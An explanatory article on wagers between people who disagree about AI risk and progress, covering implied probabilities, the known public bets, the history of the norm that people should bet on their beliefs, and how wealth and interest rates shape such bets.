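# Why few AI risk bets are made, accepted or honored

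## What an AI risk bet is and how many there have been

An AI risk bet is a wager between people who disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is or how fast it will advance. Some researchers and writers think AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans, perhaps within a few years. Others find this fanciful, or expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. The two sides often challenge each other to bet, reasoning that people state claims more carefully when they have money at risk and that a written bet leaves a record that is hard to explain away.

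A few people have made AI risk bets. The smallest was for $100, which an economist paid in 2017 to a writer who fears the end of the world. The largest was a set of three linked bets on American economic growth, which five people made in August 2026 with $300,000 at stake in total.

### Stakes, odds and implied probability

Each side of a bet has a stake, the amount it pays if it loses. The ratio of the two stakes is the odds. Suppose a pessimist, meaning the side that thinks an AI catastrophe likelier, stakes $10 against an optimist's $40 that AI will cause a disaster of some agreed size by 2035. The odds are 4:1. If the pessimist's credence in the disaster (the probability they assign to it) is *p*, their expected gain in dollars is

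40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 10,

which is zero when *p* is 0.2. So 20% is the implied probability of the bet, the credence at which someone who cares only about expected money is indifferent. The shortcut is to divide the stake of the side backing the event by the two stakes together: 10/(10 + 40) = 20%.

The optimist's expected gain is 10 − 50*p*, the pessimist's with the sign reversed, so it is positive when *p* is below 20%. Both sides therefore expect to gain whenever the pessimist's credence is above 20% and the optimist's is below it. If the pessimist's credence is 35% and the optimist's is 5%, each expects to gain $7.50.

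In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll made a bet at the same odds, with stakes a thousand times larger. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000 that American output per person would rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), give the implied probability as 20%. The side that expects the event can also put up the larger stake. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, risks $20,000 to win $2,000 if AI passes a set of tests. To expect a profit, he must think AI has more than about a 91% chance of passing.

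### From disagreement to payment

A bet has six steps: a disagreement, an offer, the terms, acceptance, a wait, and a judgment with payment. One small bet on unemployment shows all six and where problems arise.

Vasco Grilo, who writes on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good), mostly regards AI as a normal technology. He offers bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences. David Manheim, a "superforecaster" (a title the firm Good Judgment gives to people with outstanding forecasting records), expects faster change. The two agreed on a bet on 19 May 2025, and Grilo later published the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate in...* (2025). If the American unemployment rate, which was about 4% in 2024, averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo gives $2,000 to a cause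 of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim gives $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Both men signed informally, and payment is due in January 2028.

At these stakes, Manheim breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one third, while Grilo needs a chance above two thirds to expect a profit. Grilo's post originally gave his threshold as one third, but a reader corrected it.

Manheim's reasons were only partly about AI. He also expected trouble from American economic policy and saw a growing chance of recession, so he could win even if AI hadn't put anyone out of work. He said that he considered the bet close to fair and made it mostly to put his views on record. Another reader, Dan Keys, objected that bets inform onlookers when both sides think they have a large edge, and that accepting near-neutral odds for the sake of having a bet makes it somewhat less informative. Thomas Kwa thought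 3:1 odds would have better signaled where the midpoint lay.

Kwa himself declined two bets offered by Grilo. When Kwa remarked that 2029 "could be a different story", Grilo offered him $10,000 against $5,000 on unemployment in that year. Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view. Grilo then offered $12,000 against $4,000 on a 25% jump in world energy use, which Kwa had just said was more than 25% likely. Kwa agreed the bet looked favorable to him but still declined, partly because he thought the financial markets would give better odds on something so unlikely.

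The terms were still changing after the bet was accepted. When a reader asked what would happen if the official statistics became unreliable, Grilo answered that the bet would resolve based on the published figure. Manheim suggested that if the government stopped reporting the figure, they pick an arbiter or call off the bet. Grilo was willing to do that if the figure's reliability or definition changed significantly.

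### Catastrophe, capabilities and the economy

Bets about AI concern catastrophe, what AI can do by some date, or an economic effect such as growth or unemployment. Only bets on catastrophe are directly about risk. A pessimist who bet on human extinction and was right could not collect afterward, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays first. If the catastrophe has not happened by the due date, the pessimist repays a larger sum.

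Caplan (2017), an economist at George Mason University, announced the best-known bet of this kind, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may end the world. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us...* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet with the same design but far more money, which went to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms as well. In all three bets, the pessimist's side receives a payment first, and the pessimist owes double if people are still around. Ignoring interest, this implies a 50% probability of extinction, because a sure payment of $100 is worth as much as an even chance of owing $200. Interest matters over several years, though, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's first post how the arrangement differed from any other loan.

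Bettors use AI capabilities and economic effects as proxies, measurable events that stand in for the wider claim in dispute. A proxy can come true sooner than the wider claim, while both sides are alive and money is still useful, and a test score or an official statistic can settle the bet. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid AI progress in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. One reader asked what he would gain by winning if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) had arrived by then. Barnett replied in the comments that the milestones on their list fell well short of AGI.

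Betting on milestones loosens the connection to danger. One milestone was a robot that could reliably do the dishes, but another reader pointed out that an AI might rule every country on earth and still be unable to do that. It is just as easy to imagine every milestone being met without anyone being harmed.

The oldest of the well-known bets dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In that test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil argued that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain well within 30 years and could then educate a machine quickly. Kapor replied that a computer without a body or human experience could not fool a smart judge.

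Their wager, for which each man put up $10,000, was among the first on Long Bets, a public registry. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) introduced the registry to readers of *Wired*. Its foundation takes both stakes at the outset as charitable donations, invests them, and later pays the winner's chosen charity. The registry requires even odds, which suit a dispute over whether an event is more likely than not. They are of little use to a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, because at even odds that pessimist should bet against the catastrophe.

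Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out unusually strict rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three human "foils" for two hours apiece, 24 hours of conversation in all. The computer must then meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

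A three-person committee appoints the judges and fills in the details. It has one member for each bettor and a third chosen by those two. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. In 2014, some people claimed that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the test, but Kurzweil did not treat it as a win, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of a pass at 85%, in response to a question posted by Barnett (2020). A pass would prove Kurzweil right about machine intelligence but would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

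Economic bets come closer to what people fear or hope AI will do to the world. Barnett bet against fast progress in 2022, but by 2023 he thought there was a decent chance that AGI would greatly accelerate growth by 2043. Ted Sanders thought there was very little chance, and the two made a bet. Under the terms, which Caplan reproduced in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if by 1 January 2043 either inflation-adjusted world output or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in a single year. Measuring from the peak prevents a rebound from a slump from counting, and the energy clause could capture an industrial boom that the output statistics missed.

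Sanders would pay $4,000 if he lost and Barnett would pay $1,000, with both stakes held as shares of a fund that tracks the American stock market, valued at July 2023 prices. The loser pays whatever those shares are worth when the bet ends. Caplan took up the half of the same bet about economic output, also at 4:1. He explained that the stakes are in stocks because $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right about growth.

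The implied probability is again 20%, but Sanders's credence was much lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less below 1%. If explosive growth is no more likely than that, Sanders's expected gain is about $950 in 2023 values, and he could have staked up to $99,000 against Barnett's $1,000 before expecting to lose money. The odds of a bet show only that the two bettors' credences lie on opposite sides of the implied probability, not how far they are from it.

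Growth is also an odd thing for a pessimist to bet on, since Barnett's side wins if AI makes the world rich. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, describes the one economic bet that also pays out in a disaster. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins if world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, bet instead on whether the AI industry itself would collapse.

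### The known public bets

The table gives the stakes and dates that the bettors announced. It also includes a 2022 bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader who goes by Vitor, on whether image generators would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly. In the stakes column, the side betting that the event will happen comes first, except in the three prepaid bets.

| Year | Parties | Question | Stakes | Due | Status in late 2026 |
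|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Kurzweil–Kapor | Computer passes Turing test | $10,000 each, to charity | End of 2029 | Open |
| 2017 | Caplan–Yudkowsky | AI ends the world | $100 prepaid, $200 back (inflation-adjusted) | 1 January 2030 | Open |
| 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu–two takers | At least two of seven AI milestones | Up to $1,000 on offer, at 1:1 or 3:1 | Start of 2026 or 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
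| 2022 | Alexander–Vitor | Image generators draw complex scenes | $100 each | 1 June 2025 | Alexander declared victory in 2025 |
| 2023 | Barnett–Sanders | 30% jump in world output or energy use | $1,000 against $4,000, in fund shares | 1 January 2043 | Open |
| 2023 | Caplan–Barnett | 30% jump in world output | $500 against $2,000, in stocks | 1 January 2043 | Open |
| 2024 | Grilo–Colbourn | AI kills everyone by end of 2027 | €10,000 prepaid, €20,000 back (inflation-adjusted) | January 2028 | Open |
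| 2024 | Marcus–Brundage | AI can do 8 of 10 hard tasks | $20,000 against $2,000, to charity | End of 2027 | Open |
| c. 2024–25 | Caplan–Karnofsky | World output quadruples or halves | $1,000 against $5,000 | End of 2044 | Open |
| 2025 | Grilo–Manheim | US unemployment above 8% in 2027 | $1,000 against $2,000, to charity | January 2028 | Open |
| 2025 | Remmelt–Abramovitch | AI market crashes | $5,000 against $25,000 | End of 2026 | Abramovitch has asked for payment |
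| 2026 | Caplan–Colbourn | AI ends the world | $250 prepaid, $500 back (inflation-adjusted) | 1 January 2030 | Open |
| 2026 | MacAskill and two others–Moll and Ho | 15% jump in US output per person | $60,000 against $240,000 | End of 2033 | Open |

Three of these thirteen bets are about catastrophe, and four people made all three between them. The bet in the last row is about growth and involves more money than the other twelve combined.

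Nobody keeps a count of AI bets, so "few" is a judgment based on the offers and bets that people have made in public. Caplan and Colbourn, who have both made such bets, share this judgment, though neither had done a survey. Caplan wrote in 2026 that, despite Yudkowsky's following, only Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with Caplan in the nine years since Yudkowsky did. In the discussion of his bet with Grilo, Colbourn thought that large bets of this kind between strangers might be unprecedented.

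For a rough comparison with physics, one theory group at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center kept a notebook of wagers from 1985 on. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, wrote in a short history of betting for *Wired* in 2002 that the notebook held about 60 bets, several times as many as the table lists. The physicists' bets were easier to make and settle, because some were for dinners and experiments could decide the outcome.

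The table is incomplete. It omits an earlier AI bet between Caplan and Barnett, which Caplan already expected to lose in July 2023, and a bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young about robotaxis, which is the subject of a Metaculus (2025) question. Private bets become known only if someone mentions them. In the comments under Caplan's 2017 post, Yudkowsky disclosed that he had lost a bet of several thousand dollars the year before that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Another commenter wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without human values and the world survived it.

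## The norm that people should bet on what they say they believe

People who tell AI pessimists to bet are applying the norm that anyone who states a belief with confidence should be willing to put money on it. This norm is much older than the dispute about AI. It is popular with a group of economists at George Mason University and with the "rationalists", a loose movement around the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately. They argue that betting shows whether people are sincere, forces them to say exactly what they mean, leaves a record of who was right, and makes them think harder.

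### From Kant to the bettor's oath

Immanuel Kant described betting as a test of conviction in his *Critique of Pure Reason*. He wrote that people often state things with complete assurance until someone proposes a bet. A man may then discover that he is "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten", because at ten he first notices that he could be wrong. If he imagined wagering the happiness of his whole life, he would lose still more confidence. Kant added that, if there were any way to settle the question, he might well bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants.

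Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, argues that betting tests belief in only one direction. If firm belief leads a person to accept a bet, then a refusal shows that the belief was not firm. Accepting does not prove that the belief is firm, since the person may have had another reason to accept.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, developed the idea into a way of measuring belief in *Truth and Probability*, an essay he wrote in 1926. The traditional method, he observed, is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. He considered this sound in principle but inexact, because extra money matters less to people the more they have, and because some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. He therefore replaced sums of money with the value a person places on each outcome. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting α for certain and a gamble that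 yields β if a proposition is true and γ if it is false. Their degree of belief in the proposition is

(α − γ) / (β − γ).

If money stands in for value, this formula gives the probability implied by a bet. For a pessimist who stakes $10 to win $40, β is 40, γ is −10, and α, the result of not betting, is 0, so the implied probability is 10/50, or 20%. Ramsey thought people bet all the time just by acting. Someone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. He did not claim that anyone has a duty to bet.

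In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990), now an economist at George Mason, complained that academic institutions reward being popular more than being right. He proposed markets in which scientists would bet on disputed questions, creating a visible consensus that they had reason to keep honest. Funders could then choose which questions deserved research without choosing the people or the methods. In a later version of the paper, excerpted in the quotation collection *Betting*, Hanson gave the example of Julian Simon, an optimist about population and natural resources who could not compete for attention with best-selling doomsayers. In 1980, Simon bet one of them, Paul Ehrlich, that a set of commodities would be cheaper by 1990, and he won. According to Marginal Revolution (2015), Hanson's proposal inspired economists in Stockholm to set up a market on which psychology findings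 would fail to replicate.

A dissenter can get better odds from a market than from a personal challenge. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that a market pays more for being right when nearly everyone else disagrees, while an ordinary even-money bet does not. If traders put the chance of an AI disaster at 5%, a pessimist can win $19 for every $1 at risk.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, made betting a matter of personal honor in *The Bettor's Oath* (2012). People who take the oath promise that when someone challenges them they will "bet on my words, refine them, or recant". They also promise to state their reservations before the bet, to pay promptly, never to protest afterward that they were "really right", and never to shame a loser. Caplan put the probability that something in the oath was wrong at 3%, and a reader asked whether he would offer 32:1 odds on it.

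Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, had objected to this kind of norm in *Must you bet your views?* (2009). He called it a tax upon ideas because a blogger with opinions on hundreds of topics might have to answer hundreds of people wanting to bet. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls only on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

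Only one of the three ways to honor the oath produces a bet. Caplan's *The Silence of the Bets* describes the benefit of the norm as getting frivolous thinkers to silence themselves. A shortage of bets could therefore mean that people are following the norm by toning down their claims, or that they are ignoring it. Caplan blamed people's reluctance to bet. When someone asked on Twitter in 2013 why people who favor betting don't bet more, he answered that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth", in an exchange that the economist Art Carden reproduced on Econlib that year.

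### Sincerity and Nate Silver's offer

A bet can separate sincere people from exaggerators because it costs exaggerators more. Someone who risks $10 to win $40 on an AI disaster expects to profit if they really think the chance is 35%, but expects to lose $7.50 if they say 35% to get attention and privately believe 5%. Alex Tabarrok, also of George Mason, made this argument in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), whose title became the norm's best-known slogan.

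Tabarrok was defending Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the *New York Times*. Shortly before the 2012 presidential election, Silver's model gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. Joe Scarborough, a conservative television host, thought the race was 50-50 and called Silver a partisan "joke". The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* reported that Silver offered to bet him $1,000, later $2,000, that Obama would win, with the money going to the American Red Cross. Silver said the offer was half playful and half serious, and that he wanted Scarborough to put some integrity behind the insults.

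Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, had the job of judging its conduct on behalf of readers. She agreed with Silver about the statistics but thought the bet was a bad idea because it would help critics portray him as a partisan trying to sway the result. An editor responsible for standards told her that he would not want betting to become newsroom practice.

Tabarrok replied that a well-designed bet would prove Silver's neutrality. Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3:1 and 4:1, so a coin toss could decide whether he backed Obama or Mitt Romney. Tabarrok also wanted the *Times* to bet part of Silver's salary at those odds. It would pick the side at random and tell him which only after the election. Silver would then have no stake in who won, but Tabarrok thought he would have a strong interest in an accurate forecast.

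The scheme removes any reason to root for a candidate, but it gives Silver no incentive to be accurate if all he cares about is expected money. Suppose he privately believes that Obama's chance is 60% but publishes 75%. A contract that pays $100 if Obama wins then costs $75. If the coin makes Silver buy it, he expects to lose $15, and if it makes him sell it, he expects to gain $15. Before the toss he expects to break even, as he would with any other number he published. He would expect to lose money by exaggerating only if an informed opponent picked the side, because an opponent who noticed the error would always sell him the contract at $75.

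Silver offered even stakes, which implied a probability of 50%. If Scarborough meant "50-50" literally, he would have expected neither to gain nor to lose by accepting, so his silence would have been consistent with what he said, even though Silver thought his own side of the bet was favorable.

Caplan draws a stronger conclusion from refusals to bet than Tabarrok's argument supports. In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, he claims that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. A writer on Econlib compared this attitude to that of boys who dare a classmate to pull a girl's ponytail and call him afraid when he won't, though politeness or kindness could also be his reason.

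### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists have tested whether money changes what people say they believe. In surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may believe different things, or they may just be giving answers that favor their party.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions about politics and offered a random part of the sample a reward for correct answers. In their first experiment, the reward was a better chance in a prize draw, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by about 55%. In the second, run online, the gap shrank by about 60% when they paid small amounts of cash for correct answers, or by about 80% when they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know". Much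 of the disagreement came from people giving answers that favored their party but that they didn't believe, and some of the rest came from people who didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favor.

For *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna ran two nationally representative surveys on the state of the economy. They offered some respondents money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen request to be accurate. Both treatments significantly reduced the difference between the answers given by supporters of different parties, so a request can get more serious answers even without money.

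These experiments are good evidence that people slant what they say when nothing depends on it, but much weaker evidence about bets on AI. The questions already had answers, which some respondents knew or could have worked out, and the researchers could score the responses at once. Nobody can look up whether AI will cause a disaster by 2035. If a pessimist sincerely believes 35% and an optimist sincerely believes 5%, a payment due in 2035 gives neither a better answer to report. The respondents also had nothing to lose, whereas a bettor has to risk a stake and find someone to take the other side.

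### Precise wording, a record and harder thinking

People who bet on whether the world will end have to agree on what would count, which they can leave unsaid in an argument. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky would also lose if a person deliberately ended the world with an AI under their control, since his fear is of AI that nobody controls.

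The terms of a proposed bet can also show that two people are arguing about different things. In 2009, the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's forecast that American output, adjusted for inflation, would be 15.6% higher in 2013 than in 2008. A reader of Cowen's post objected that Krugman considered the government's stimulus far too small, so he had no reason to expect the forecast to come true. If the reader was right, the bet would have tested a claim that Krugman hadn't made.

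If the norm spread, some debates might become less honest, even when the bets that follow have precise terms. One reader of the bettor's oath worried about sandbagging, in which a person who knows a subject well makes bad arguments on purpose to tempt someone into betting against them.

Caplan concedes in *What a Bet Shows* that a single bet shows little. For example, Silver gave Obama a 73.6% chance of winning and Scarborough gave him 50%, so Obama's victory was only about one and a half times as likely on Silver's view as on Scarborough's. But Caplan compares a long record to a tennis ranking, and argues in that post that someone who wins 14 bets out of 14 almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment. He later reported on Econlib that he had won all 20 of his bets that had come due.

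Whether 14 straight wins show skill or caution depends on the odds. Someone with a 50% chance of winning each bet has one chance in 16,384 of winning all 14, while someone with a 95% chance of winning each has about a 49% chance. In 2007, Caplan staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president (Caplan, 2016). He needed a better than 99.5% chance of winning to expect a profit, so winning showed very little about his judgment.

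Readers of Caplan's blog Bet On It have asked whether he seeks out easy targets. They also recalled that he won a bet about the breakup of the European Union by about 30 days. He had bet in 2008 that no large member would leave before 2020, and Britain left at the end of January 2020. One reader thought a loss would have been misleading, because the original dispute was about whether the union would collapse. Caplan's winning streak may end with his early AI bet against Barnett, which he expects to lose. Metaculus now has a series of questions where people can forecast how Caplan's bets will turn out, which gives the open bets a probability before they are resolved.

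Defenders of small bets say that the record of the bet matters more than the money. In the comments under a post by Caplan on Econlib (2016), one reader argued that the real penalty for a bad bet is public humiliation, because people usually forget bad predictions. Another replied that Caplan's oath forbids winners to shame losers. This is a good objection, because if $100 is trivial to both bettors and nobody may embarrass the loser, little deters careless claims except the loser's own discomfort at being wrong in public.

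The claim that bets make people think harder goes back to Kant's example of a man betting ducats, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. A LessWrong post, *[Link] Bet Your Friends to Be More Right*, shared an account by someone who had started betting with a friend. Both became careful about everyday remarks, because it was embarrassing to say "I bet you anything that I'll be on time" and then decline to bet. Another contributor to the site proposed using bets to save a judge's time. Two people who disagree would each stake $100 on whom the judge would side with after a long hearing, and if either refused, the judge could skip the hearing. The bettors would be predicting the judge's opinion rather than the facts, so a persuasive person could win while being wrong.

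Publishing a bet's terms at least lets other people check the arithmetic. One reader found a mistake in Grilo's break-even probability and corrected it, which readers could not have done if Grilo had only stated a credence in an essay.

### The norm in arguments about AI

In disputes over AI, optimists have invoked the norm against pessimists more often than the reverse, as in the offers from Barnett and Besiroglu and from Grilo. Yudkowsky is unusual in having accepted a bet, with Caplan, on the end of the world itself. Caplan wrote that many people in Yudkowsky's position would have dismissed an opponent who found their fears fanciful, but that Caplan's betting record impressed Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had Caplan announce that the bet was an attempt to exploit his "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending.

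One forum debate began within a year after *AI 2027* was published. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A writer gave about a 60% chance to the kind of economic growth such scenarios depict, well above 10% a year and perhaps above 100%. A critic pointed out that the writer was offering to bet only on 10% growth in the United States in a single year out of the next 15. The critic suggested that the writer was extremely averse to risk, didn't believe his own claims, or had left out the fine print.

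The writer answered that he was not very confident about the next few years and put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%. His reply supports the explanation about fine print, because a person can consistently give 60% to an eventual boom and less than 50% to one by 2029. The critic's challenge was more useful for getting the writer to specify a date than for testing his sincerity, which the critic had questioned because the offer was modest. The writer gave the date before the two had agreed on any stakes.

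The norm is hard to apply to some warnings about AI because they are conditional. A pessimist may believe that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments restrain its development. A reader of Caplan's oath observed about conditional claims in general that a bet on what would follow from an event is called off if the event doesn't happen. If governments restrain AI and no catastrophe follows, the outcome doesn't show which side was right.

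The growth bet of August 2026, with MacAskill on one side and Moll on the other, prompted Tabarrok to qualify his well-known slogan that a bet is a tax on bullshit. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, he wrote that he didn't think either side was "BSing". He thought they had a genuine and important disagreement, and he would side with Moll. If he is right that everyone involved was sincere, the bet's value lies not in exposing insincerity but in its written terms and the record it will leave by the end of 2033.

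## Wealth, risk and waiting: when both sides gain from a bet

Two people who disagree sharply about AI can find odds that look profitable to both of them and still have good reason not to bet. The simple break-even calculation treats every dollar alike, whether it arrives next week or in 2033 and whether losing it would be an annoyance or a disaster. Accounting for wealth and waiting rules out some bets between people who disagree and makes a few bets attractive to people who agree.

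### How much to risk

Ramsey noted that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Economists often express this with logarithmic utility, the assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. Doubling someone's wealth then always does them the same amount of good, and losing all of it is infinitely bad. A person with wealth *W* who can stake *S* to win *B* on an event, and whose credence in the event is *p*, should accept if

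*p* ln(1 + *B*/*W*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *S*/*W*) > 0.

The first term is the benefit of winning and the second, which is negative, is the harm of losing, each weighted by its probability.

MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, which implies a probability of 20%. For someone on MacAskill's side whose entire wealth was $50,000, winning would multiply that wealth by 1.8 and losing by 0.8. The logarithms are about 0.588 and −0.223, so this person's expected log wealth is unchanged by the bet when the probability of the event is 0.223/(0.588 + 0.223), or about 27.5%. Someone with $100,000 on Moll's side would finish with either 1.1 or 0.6 times their wealth, and by the same measure should bet only if they put the probability below about 15.7%.

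If the first person's credence is 25% and the second's is 5%, the first expects to gain $2,500 and the second $7,500, yet the first should refuse. Two people whose credences both lie between 15.7% and 27.5% won't bet at these stakes, even if one credence is above 20% and the other below.

The gap closes as the stakes become small compared with the bettors' wealth. If each had $1 million, the two thresholds would be 20.4% and 19.6%. Risk aversion therefore shrinks bets more than it prevents them. The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the best size. It says that someone who wins *b* dollars for each dollar staked, and who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, should stake the fraction

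*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

At 4:1 odds, a person with 25% credence should stake 6.25% of their wealth, which is $3,125 out of $50,000. With 27.5% credence, the best stake is about $4,700. A $10,000 stake is a little more than twice that, which adds about enough risk to cancel the whole benefit of the bet.

The smaller bet may not be worth anyone's time. For the person with $50,000 and a credence of 25%, staking $3,125 to win $12,500 is worth about as much as a gift of $370. They would also have to find an opponent, agree on the wording and wait seven years for the result.

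Logarithmic utility is a reasonable assumption for money people spend on themselves, but less so for donations. To a large charity, $20,000 is worth nearly twice as much as $10,000, so a donor can be almost indifferent to risk. This may be one reason so many AI bets pay a charity. Grilo paid his €10,000 to PauseAI out of money he would otherwise have given away, and he comments in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that it felt basically like making a big donation.

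### Waiting and the implied interest rate

In a prepaid bet, the pessimist receives a sum now and repays *m* times as much after *T* years if the catastrophe has not come. Let *d* be the pessimist's credence in doom by then, and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that the money could earn in the meantime. Each dollar received today would be worth (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars on the due date, and the expected repayment is (1 − *d*)*m*. The pessimist gains in money terms only if

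(1 − *d*)*m* < (1 + *r*)^*T*.

The inequality is reversed for the optimist and uses the optimist's own credence and return. If the probability of doom is zero, the bet is a loan at an interest rate of *m*^(1/*T*) − 1.

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year. When Caplan announced the bet, he wrote that he saw it primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and he thought they were far more likely to exceed that than the world was to end. If Yudkowsky could earn 5% a year, the $100 would grow to about $189, and he would come out ahead on average as long as his credence in doom was above about 6%, which it could easily be.

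The terms protect Caplan's repayment against inflation and Yudkowsky's death. Caplan is to get back twice what he paid in real terms, and if the official price index is retired or becomes "totally bogus", the two will choose another or ask a third party. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided that person inherited more than $200 from him. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, not just uncontrolled AI, since he couldn't collect whatever the cause.

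Yudkowsky cautioned in the comments that the bet did not necessarily mean he held a strong view. A reader complained that so many variables made it hard to infer much about anyone's beliefs.

The two later prepaid bets also double the money, but over a much shorter time. Colbourn's debt to Grilo runs from the spring of 2024 to January 2028, which Grilo counted as 3.67 years, so the implied interest rate is about 21%. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in 2026 in return for $500 at the start of 2030. Caplan called this a much better deal for him than the 2017 bet, because he would double his money in less than four years instead of 12 or 13. He added that AI had advanced faster than most people expected, so pessimists should see his defeat as more foreseeable than before.

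The table shows how high a pessimist's credence in doom must be to break even, depending on what the money could earn. The last row assumes exactly four years, so the true figures are slightly higher.

| Bet | Years | Implied interest rate | Break-even credence at 2% return | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% | 0% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 | 21% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
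| Caplan–Colbourn | 4 | 19% | 46% | 39% | 27% |

The value of the long bet depends heavily on the interest rate. Someone who can earn 10% a year profits from Yudkowsky's side even if the world is certain to survive. Two people who agree completely about AI can both gain from such a bet if one has better uses for money than the other. Over 13 years, $100 grows to about $241 at a 7% return and to about $129 at 2%. Someone earning 7% would therefore be happy to take $100 now and owe $200 later, and someone earning 2% would be happy to pay the $100 and be owed the $200.

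The shorter bets depend more on the chance of doom. In his post, Grilo noted that global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, so his €10,000 would otherwise have grown by a factor of 1.20. The bet was due to return twice his stake, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment. He put the chance of extinction at about one in ten million a year, so the main danger was that Colbourn might not pay, and he expected to receive 90% of the repayment.

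Colbourn wrote in the discussion that he put about even odds on never having to repay, while Grilo said that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell a little after January 2028. Grilo concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little money, but this ignores interest. At exactly even odds, the expected repayment is €10,000, and €10,000 invested at 5% would have grown to about €12,000.

Both men could therefore expect to gain, and the difference in their credences was more than enough to explain the bet. But Colbourn also expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived, and he thought a given sum would do PauseAI far more than twice as much good now as in 2028. If either belief was correct, what he received was worth more than the repayment even with *d* at zero. One commenter pointed out more generally that such a bet can be good for a pessimist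 who is really betting on high returns to capital.

Risk and waiting can together stop a bet before the two sides get to the question of AI. When Grilo invited bets against short AI timelines, a forum user proposed that Grilo pay him $50,000 immediately and get back $75,000 if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. To get this figure, the user multiplied $50,000 by 1.2 for the odds, added 4.5% annual interest over five and a half years, and rounded down a little. Grilo answered that $50,000 was a large fraction of his savings and that he would want a higher interest rate, because stocks might return around 10% a year. At that rate, $50,000 would grow to about $84,000, so he would do worse by winning the bet than by leaving his money in stocks. He also agreed that AI would have largely automated software engineering by then, but disagreed about whether explosive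 growth would follow.

### Why not borrow from a bank?

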